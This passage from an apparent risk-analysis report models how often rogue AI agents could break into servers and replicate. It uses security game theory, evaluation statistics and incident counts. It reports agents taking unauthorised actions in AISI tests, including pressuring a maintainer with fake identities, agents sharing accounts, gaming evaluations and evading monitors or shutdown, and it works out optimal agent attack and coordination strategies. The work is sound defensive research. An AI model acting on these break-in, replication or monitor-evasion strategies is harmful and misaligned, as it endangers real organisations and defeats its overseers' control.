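Lye and Wing (2002), in *Game Strategies in Network Security*, apply this to a network with a web server, a file server and a workstation. A state records which programs run on each machine, whether an account is compromised, whether data has been stolen or corrupted, and how much traffic each connection carries. This gives about four billion possible states, of which their example uses 18. The attacker's reward is mostly the number of minutes the administrator needs to repair the damage, such as ten for restarting a service and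 removing a compromised account. They set the reward for stealing important financial data at 999.

In one scenario, the attacker reaches the workstation in four moves that succeed with probabilities 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. In a static tree, the attacker's chance of success would be the product of these, 0.225. In the game, the administrator may remove the compromised account halfway through, so the chance of success also depends on when the administrator acts. Lye and Wing chose the transition probabilities by intuition and suggest that case studies, statistics or simulations could supply better ones.

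The best strategy for one attempt may be a poor one for a campaign. In the small game, suppose the agent can keep trying until the owner detects it. A failed try leads to detection 20% of the time if the owner is monitoring and 5% of the time if it is patching. With V as the agent's chance of eventual success, each entry in the table becomes

s + (1 − s)(1 − d)V

where s is the old entry and d the detection probability. V has to equal the value of the game with these new entries, and the solution is V = 0.34. The owner should patch 56% of the time, almost the same as before, but the agent should now use the flaw 91% of the time instead of 38%. Monitoring has become more valuable to the owner because it can end the campaign, and the agent has to offset this by favouring the route that works best against monitoring. If the agent kept to 38%, an owner who always monitored would hold it to a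 23% chance.

These strategies specify each player's action in each state, so both players have to know the current state. Lye and Wing recognise that an administrator may not notice a compromised account, and give the administrator no actions in such states. But an owner can reinstall a server as a precaution even when there is no sign of a break-in.

### FlipIt: control that changes hands unseen

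*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) analyses such precautions as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a server or a password. Either can move at any time, at a cost, and whoever moved last has control. A player learns who was in control only by moving. If the resource is a server, the owner could move by completely reinstalling it, and the agent could move by breaking in again.

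In the simplest version, each side moves at regular intervals from a random starting time. Suppose the owner reinstalls the server every ten days and the agent breaks in every 20 days, so the agent moves at half the owner's rate. In any ten-day interval between reinstallations, there is a 50% chance that the agent breaks in. The break-in is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so the agent then keeps control for five days on average. Overall it has control for 2.5 days out of ten, or a quarter of the time. In general, if the attacker moves no faster than the defender,

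attacker's share of time = attacker's rate / (2 × defender's rate)

If the attacker is faster, the same formula with the roles reversed gives the defender's share.

Each player wants to be in control for a large share of the time at a low cost. Suppose a reinstallation costs the owner as much as one day of control is worth to it, and a break-in costs the agent two days' worth. Van Dijk and colleagues derive an equilibrium in which the owner moves every four days and the agent every eight, so the agent again has control a quarter of the time. If the cost of a break-in fell by 90%, the agent would move every two days and the owner only every ten, and the agent would have control 90% of the time.

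At the original costs, the owner can also drive the agent out by committing to reinstall slightly more often than every four days. Each break-in then gives the agent less than two days of control on average, so it does better not to attack. Once break-ins are 90% cheaper, the owner would have to reinstall every 9.6 hours, which costs more than the server is worth. Van Dijk and colleagues therefore advise defenders to make their own moves cheap, for example by using virtual machines that they can quickly rebuild from a clean copy.

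If the owner reinstalls at regular intervals, an agent that can find out when the last reinstallation took place can break in right after each one and have control almost all the time. Van Dijk and colleagues show that the owner can prevent this by making the time to the next reinstallation exponentially distributed, so that knowing when the last one happened doesn't help predict the next. With the original costs and an average of four days between reinstallations, the agent's best response is to break in every 6.7 days, which gives it control 48% of the time. An attacker may also learn the defender's timing as it plays. *QFlip* (2019) uses reinforcement learning to time a player's moves.

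But random timing doesn't help in every version of the game. *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015) finds that defending at regular intervals can be a best response even though the attacker sees everything the defender does. This is presumably because an attacker that sees each move as it happens doesn't need to predict it.

FlipIt has two limits when applied to the server example. Every move in FlipIt succeeds, so one move by the agent has to represent a series of attempts. With a 0.029 chance of success per attempt, a series takes 34.5 attempts on average, and the number varies a lot. The share of time in control is also the wrong measure for an agent that needs the server only once. In Palisade's tests, a replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so an agent that controlled the server a quarter of the time would have far more time than it needed to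 spread.

For games with several servers, *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) describes an extension called FlipThem, in which a player needs either all of the resources (AND) or just one (OR). If an agent controls each of ten servers a quarter of the time, independently, it controls at least one 94% of the time and all ten about one millionth of the time.

### Do the assumptions fit AI agents?

Most of these games assume that each player knows what the other wants. But an owner is unlikely to know how much a rogue agent values a lasting copy, or whether it minds losing an account. One way to handle this is a Bayesian game, in which players assign probabilities to what they don't know about each other. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) uses this approach for a version of FlipIt with an insider.

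*Defending Against Advanced Persistent Threats using Game-Theory* (2022) proposes a simpler method for when the attacker's gains are unknown, which is to assume that the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Solving this game gives a guaranteed upper limit on the defender's expected loss. In the small game, an owner who patches 54% of the time keeps the agent's chance of success to at most 0.057 per attempt, whatever the agent wants and however well or badly it plays.

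The guarantee requires a complete list of actions and correct probabilities. If the agent also has a third route that works 9% of the time regardless of what the owner does, the limit rises from 0.057 to at least 0.09. The deterrence example has no such guarantee, because whether the agent stays away depends on what it would gain and lose by attacking.

An agent may also play irrationally, either by favouring one method out of habit or by misunderstanding the game it is in. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI probably never used. An owner can sometimes exploit such mistakes. If an agent uses the credential 90% of the time, an owner who always monitors lowers its chance of success from 0.057 to 0.037. But an agent that notices this can switch to the flaw and succeed 10% of the time.

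The models above have a single attacker, but many copies of an agent may behave differently. Suppose the owner chooses once which route to guard, and 20 copies then make one attempt each. If each copy independently uses the flaw with probability 0.38, at least one succeeds with probability 69%. But copies of one model tend to make the same choice. If all 20 use whichever route the first one picks, the chance falls to 62%, because they may all pick the guarded route. A coordinator could avoid this by sending eight copies through the flaw and 12 through the credential, which gives 69% without randomness.

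A coordinated population is also harder to deter. In the deterrence example, suppose every attempt, successful or not, gives the other copies information worth $2. The owner then has to monitor more than 80% of the time, rather than 60%, to make an attack unprofitable. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident gave up their own chance of success to help others, so an owner who considers only what one copy stands to gain may monitor too little.

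### Giving agents the solution to a game

Language models don't necessarily work out good strategies for such games by themselves, so the system in *Cybersecurity AI* does it for them. It turns an agent's logs into an attack graph, calculates an equilibrium and adds a short summary to the agent's instructions. In the game, the defender inspects one point in the graph without knowing where the attacker is, while the attacker moves a random number of steps towards its target. Solving the game takes a few milliseconds, while a language model takes about 10 to 60 seconds to draw the graph.

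The researchers tested this in 44 runs against one practice target, with a limit of about 40 minutes per run.

| Guidance | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 15 | 13% |
| Summary written by fixed rules | 3 of 15 | 20% |
| Summary written by a language model | 6 of 14 | 43% |

The abstract reports an improvement from 20.0% to 42.9% between the two kinds of summary, not between unguided and guided agents. The improvement over unguided agents is larger, but the sample is small. If guidance made no difference, a gap at least as large as the observed one, two successes against six, would still occur about 11% of the time.

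It is also unclear how much the game theory contributed. The rule-based summaries drew on similar equilibrium calculations but led to only one more success than no guidance. The test didn't include summaries that a language model wrote without an equilibrium, so the benefit may have come mostly from a clear summary of the agent's progress. The attack graphs didn't contain measured success probabilities. The system estimated each route's effort from the number of messages, the amount of text and the cost in the logs.

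The researchers also ran contests in which teams of agents attacked each other's systems while defending their own. A team whose attacking and defending agents shared one graph won 52% of its matches against an unguided team and lost 29%. Against a team whose attackers and defenders received separate guidance, it won 55% and lost 15%. This suggests that sharing information mattered at least as much as having an equilibrium, since both teams in the second contest had one. Most of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, which makes the agent software and the model used in the 44 runs, so an independent replication would make the results more convincing.

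## Estimating the inputs for AI agents

An analyst can replace some of the invented numbers in a tree or a game with measurements, because evaluators can run the same AI agent against the same target many times. The simplest estimate of p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is the fraction of runs that succeeded. The estimate's reliability depends on the number of runs and on what each run included.

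### From test runs to a probability

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs such tests on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The agent has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* reported a success rate of six in ten for a newer version of the same model and three in ten for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

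Three successes in ten runs are consistent with a wide range of success probabilities per attempt. The 95% confidence interval is 6.7% to 65%. If the probability p were 6.7%, three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 65%, three or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. If p is 0.3, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. That chance is 50% at the lower end of the interval and nearly 100% at the upper end.

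The interval for six successes in ten is 26% to 88%, which overlaps with the earlier one. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap this large would occur about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed AISI's other network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which is a stronger sign of progress because the earlier version had never finished it.

An analyst can average over all possible values of p instead of picking one. If every value was equally plausible before the test, then after three successes in ten runs p has a Beta(4, 8) distribution, with a mean of 0.33. Averaged over this distribution, the chance of at least one success in ten further attempts is 94.5%, compared with 98.3% if p is fixed at that mean. The averaged figure is lower because all ten attempts have the same unknown p, so uncertainty about p has the same effect as a shared cause of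 failure.

### What one run includes

Each of these runs could use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The agent could retry failed steps within that budget, so the 0.3 already includes many tries. An analyst who also applied the formulas for saved progress would count those tries twice.

The token budget also affects p. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit. A separate set of shorter exercises, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, included six tasks that would take an expert over eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and also solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. A success rate of 30% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

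Some models make poor use of a larger budget. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, tested models released by the end of January 2026 on exercises that require breaking into a system to find a hidden string of text. The agents tended either to succeed on the first try or to get stuck because they failed to correct their errors or change their approach. Such a model would gain little from retries within a run, and an attacker might do better to start fresh runs. AISI reports that the most recent models gain the most from extra tokens.

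Partial progress is a poor substitute for p. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, or 69%, but it finished only 30% of its runs. Its seven unfinished runs averaged about 18 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never reached the end. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) scores attacks on the same network by nine milestones rather than by completion. Milestones are useful for comparing models that never finish, but an attacker that needs the last milestone gains nothing from reaching the first eight unless it can continue from there later.

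The runs also started with the agent already inside the network, so 0.3 is the probability of completing all the steps after access. If the later steps in the server example were as hard as those in AISI's network, the analyst would multiply 0.3 by the 0.145 chance of access, which gives 0.0435.

The network also had no defenders, and the agent paid no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Suppose a defender had a 2% chance of detecting the agent at each of the 32 steps, and detection ended the attempt. The probability that an attempt succeeds would then fall from 0.3 to 0.3 × 0.98^32, or 0.157, and ten independent attempts would have an 82% chance of at least one success. With a 10% chance of detection per step, the probability per attempt would fall to 0.010 and the chance over ten attempts to 10%. For a defended network, the assumed detection rate can therefore affect the estimate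 more than the small number of runs does.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions that agents cheated in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, for example by hacking the evaluation. An evaluator who counts those runs as successes overestimates p for the intended path, though the hack may be a path the analyst's tree should have included.

### When every run fails

If none of n runs succeeds, dividing successes by runs gives p = 0, and the formula for repeated attempts then gives no risk for any number of attempts. A more useful figure is the largest p at which n failures in a row would still happen 5% of the time:

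(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 runs this upper limit is 5.8%. A quick approximation is 3/n, which gives 6%.

An agent with the 0.029 chance of success per attempt from the server example would fail all 50 runs 23% of the time, so a test of this size could easily miss that the agent can succeed. Ruling out 0.029 at 95% confidence takes 102 failures in a row. The agent also needs 102 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, because in both cases the chance of failing every attempt must be at most 5%.

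The upper limit can also be applied to a whole series of attempts. Putting this p into the formula for N attempts gives

upper limit on total risk = 1 − 0.05^(N/n)

After 50 failed runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts is 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%. The failed runs therefore don't rule out an agent that would almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts.

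Solving for n gives the number of failure-free runs an evaluator needs to keep the total risk below a chosen level r:

n = N × ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r)

| Highest acceptable total risk | Failure-free runs per real attempt | Runs needed for 700 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 20,000 |
| 1% | 298 | 209,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 | 2.1 million |

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If each of 700 agents made one independent attempt, showing that the total risk is below 1% would take 209,000 runs with no successes. With a budget of 100 million tokens per run, that comes to 21 trillion tokens.

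These are upper limits, and the average risk is lower. If every value of p was equally plausible before testing, the chance of at least one success in N attempts after n failures is N/(n + N + 1). This gives 66% for 100 attempts after 50 failures, and 69,299 failure-free runs would be enough for the 1% target. But the average depends heavily on the starting assumption, and 50 runs aren't enough to determine which assumption is right. Under the earlier beta distribution, in which most targets are very hard, the chance of at least one success in 100 more attempts on the same target after 50 failures is only 10%.

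Evaluators can learn more from the same effort by testing stages separately. Suppose an attack has ten stages and each works half the time. A complete run succeeds about once in 1,000 times, and 500 complete runs would all fail 61% of the time. If the evaluator instead makes 50 tries at each stage and multiplies the ten success rates, the standard error of the result is about 45% of its value. This estimate is still rough, but it is much more informative than 500 failed runs, which would show only that p is below 0.6%.

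Each stage has to start from a situation the agent would really have reached, which is difficult to arrange. If the evaluator sets up access neatly, the agent starts with a working connection and a clear record of what it has done. An agent that got in by itself may have an unstable connection and little room left in its context window.

People sometimes use the absence of disasters outside the laboratory in the same way. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on several cyber benchmarks, yet GPT-5.5's release caused no cyber catastrophe. That amounts to zero known successes in an unknown number of attempts. If hardly anyone tried, or if the developer's safeguards stopped most of those who did, the lack of a catastrophe puts almost no limit on how high p could be for a rogue agent without those safeguards.

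### Counting rare incidents

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an unplanned measurement on the live internet in July 2026. AISI was comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models, and had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure an open-source maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

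Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a nominal 95% interval of about 4% to 15%. That average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If the five other models all behaved alike, zero in 44 runs would still be consistent with a true rate as high as 6.6%, so the test doesn't show that they are safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

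The interval for all 122 runs is also too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity. If two of the ten runs had started such behaviour and the other eight had followed from them, the rate of new starts would be 2 in 122, or 1.6%, with an interval of 0.2% to 5.8%. An estimate for a rogue population needs both this rate, which measures how often the behaviour begins, and the higher rate from all ten runs, which measures how common it becomes once agents can find one another's work.

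These are rates of unauthorised action, not of successful attacks. They belong in the estimate of N, since an agent that never goes beyond its task makes no attempts. The rates also depend on the test. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits, although agents also misbehaved in runs without that mistake.

The incident also gives one data point on detection. The unauthorised actions began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed suspicious traffic on 28 July, then stopped all the runs within an hour. The team noticed the traffic through general network monitoring, because nobody was watching the evaluation itself as it ran. A model with a fixed detection rate per action would not reproduce this pattern, in which the actions went undetected for several days and then all the runs were stopped at once.

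Anthropic's figures show how much an estimated rate can depend on the denominator. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its cyber evaluation runs in July and found three in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. That is about one in 47,000, with an interval of roughly one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. But a model could do this only if a configuration error had connected its supposedly sealed environment to the internet, so the relevant probability for a rogue agent is the share of runs with such a connection that led to a break-in. If there were 300 such runs, for example, the rate would be 1% instead of 0.002%.

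The models also had reason to think they were still in an exercise, because their instructions stated that they had no internet access. Only the newest of the three, a research prototype, concluded that its target was real and stopped. An incident rate measured on one model may therefore be too high or too low for its successor.

### How strong is the evidence on replication?

To estimate the chance of a lasting copy, an analyst needs evidence on replication in particular. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies from 2024 and 2025 on eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Several studies count towards more than one property:

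- Autonomous replication: Pan and colleagues; Black and colleagues.
- Agency, the ability to plan and act independently: Lynch and colleagues; Kwa and Cheng; Kwa and colleagues.
- Self-preservation: Lynch and colleagues; Greenblatt and colleagues.
- Strategic deception: Lynch and colleagues; Greenblatt and colleagues; Weij and colleagues; Phuong and colleagues; Meinke and colleagues; Benton and colleagues; Järviniemi and Hubinger.
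- Situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances: Greenblatt and colleagues; Phuong and colleagues; Needham and colleagues; Binder and colleagues; Laine and colleagues; Betley and colleagues.
- Reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in how developers score a model: Bondarenko and colleagues; Denison and colleagues.
- Persuasion: Salvi and colleagues; Benton and colleagues.
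- Goal misgeneralisation, the pursuit of a goal that only happened to fit the training: another paper by Betley and colleagues.

Three of the reviewers rated each study separately. They asked whether it measures what it is meant to measure, whether it covers the whole property, and whether its results would hold outside the test. They found the evidence weakly plausible for six properties and weakly implausible for situational awareness. They rated the evidence for replication "speculative" because Pan and colleagues found evidence that models can replicate, while Black and colleagues found evidence that they can't yet.

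The label "speculative" describes the evidence and doesn't mean that the probability is low. The review's rules assign it automatically when there is one weak study on each side. The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, because one tested many separate tasks that replication requires, while the other tested a few scenarios that were more complete. Neither took an agent through a realistic series of obstacles, such as getting computing power and avoiding detection. Both studies therefore measured some leaves of an attack tree but not its root.

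The review's search for studies also ended in August 2025, so it doesn't include Palisade's later tests, in which agents completed the whole cycle on deliberately weak machines. If the reviewers rated those tests as they rated Pan and colleagues, two studies would support replication and one would count against it, and the label might change to "weakly plausible". The review would still not give a value of p for ordinary servers. None of the 19 studies got the best rating for how well its results would hold outside the test. Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to get that rating for the most dangerous abilities, since they can't release an agent to see whether it spreads.

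The ratings call for some caution because the reviewers favoured influential studies, which probably report more striking results than average. They also consulted AI-generated assessments without strictly separating this from their own scoring, so the three votes may share some errors.

METR studied whether a rogue group of agents could survive once someone tries to stop it. For its Frontier Risk Report, it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep it running if the company made a determined effort to shut it down.

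A model of repeated attempts should therefore separate the chance that a rogue deployment starts from the chance that it survives. Suppose agents start 20 rogue deployments in a year, and each has a 5% chance of surviving until it has spread beyond the company. If their outcomes are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one survives. If the first discovery leads the company to search everywhere and shut down the rest, the 20 deployments act more like a single attempt, and the total risk could be much nearer 5%.

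METR's evidence on monitoring also shows why one fixed detection probability may be wrong. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The same monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read his or her notes and brainstorming. Current models have to write out much of their reasoning on hard tasks, so METR thinks they would find it very hard to fool the monitors.

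These conclusions about monitoring and shutdown apply only to machines the company controls and to the models of early 2026. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

### A risk model for human attackers

To get from a probability per attempt to a yearly risk, the analyst has to combine it with estimates of N and of the damage. The model by Murray and colleagues does this for nine types of AI-assisted cyber attack by human groups. For each type, the expected yearly damage comes from four factors:

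number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success comes from a series of steps based on the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. Murray and colleagues first used threat reports, past cases and expert review to estimate all four factors for attackers who use little or no AI. They then estimated how the factors would change as AI systems improve on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, which test whether agents can solve security exercises and find or exploit software flaws.

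Nine cybersecurity experts supplied those second estimates for one of the nine attack types. They gave their figures in two rounds with a discussion in between (a Delphi study). To produce estimates on a larger scale, Murray and colleagues used language models as simulated experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew random values from each expert's estimates thousands of times and combined the results into a distribution of yearly damage.

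The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and attempts, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed one. The disagreement still suggests that N may be the weakest input. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts, but predicted a smaller increase in quantities and expressed less uncertainty. If several simulated experts run on the same language model, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

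The factors can depend on one another. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out weak, with 10 attempts a year at p = 0.01, or strong, with 100 attempts a year at p = 0.05. Multiplying the averages, 55 attempts and p = 0.03, gives 1.65 successes a year. The true average is 2.55, because many attempts and a high p occur together. Murray and colleagues allow for some of this by tying all four factors to the same benchmark scores and by sampling each expert's estimates together.

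The four factors leave no room for dependence between attempts over time. A failed attempt doesn't change the odds of the next one, a defender who stops one attacker doesn't block the others, and a success doesn't create another attacker. These omissions matter less for expected damage from human groups. Shared causes of failure leave the average number of successes unchanged, and a criminal group doesn't double in size whenever it breaks into a company. For rogue copies, every factor needs a different treatment:

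| Factor | Human attackers | Rogue copies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Estimated before the year begins | Rises with each lasting copy and falls with each shutdown |
| Attempts per attacker | Limited mainly by labour | Limited by computing power, accounts and time until shutdown |
| Chance of success | Differs between groups | Largely the same for all copies, and changes as copies share lessons or defenders patch flaws |
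| Damage per success | Mostly money lost by the victim | Also includes what the new copy does next |

With the earlier figures of 50 attempts per copy and p = 0.029, ten copies produce an average of 14.5 new copies, the product of the first three factors. The next two generations add 21 and 30, for a total of 66. The four-factor product counts only the first generation.

There is also no baseline for how often rogue agents attack, whereas police reports and insurance claims give some idea of how often criminals attack companies. The closest substitutes are incidents in tests, such as those in ten of AISI's 122 runs, and these happened under conditions that make misbehaviour more likely than usual. Even for human attackers, where more data exists, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

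### How to report an estimate

A reader can check or update a risk estimate only if it comes with the assumptions that turn p into a total. An analyst should therefore state five things:

1. The period, along with the model version. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two newer models then exceeded that trend. A value of p from a January test may be far too low by December.
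2. The unit of attempt: where it starts, what counts as success, and how many tries, tokens or hours it may use. N has to count attempts of exactly this kind.
3. The range of N, with a reason for the upper end, such as the available computing power. If successes add copies, the analyst should give the number of attempts per copy before shutdown and calculate N from that.
4. The dependence between attempts, including whether they hit the same target and how likely it is that the model has a blind spot that defeats all of them.
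5. The detection assumption, including whether detection ends one attempt, one campaign or the activity of every copy.

The server example covers one month, with one attempt on each of N separate servers, no saved progress and no growth in the population. The average p is 0.029 throughout. There is again a 20% chance that the model has a blind spot, meaning that it can't do one of the steps on any server. Under the detection assumption, each failed attempt has a 2% chance of leading defenders to a countermeasure that stops every copy.

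| Attempts in the month | Independent and undetected | With blind spot | With detection | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.5% | 24.7% | 23.4% | 22.7% |
| 100 | 94.7% | 78.0% | 59.5% | 52.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 80.0% | 59.9% | 52.2% |

For ten attempts, the columns hardly differ, and the uncertainty in p matters more. If 0.029 came from a test with three successes in 100 runs, its 95% interval would be about 0.6% to 8.5%, and the chance of success in ten independent attempts would be between 6% and 59%. For 1,000 independent and undetected attempts, the chance of success is 99.8% even at the lower end of that interval. With 1,000 attempts, more test runs of the same kind would therefore add little, and the analyst would learn more by finding out whether the copies share a blind spot and how quickly defenders could stop them all.
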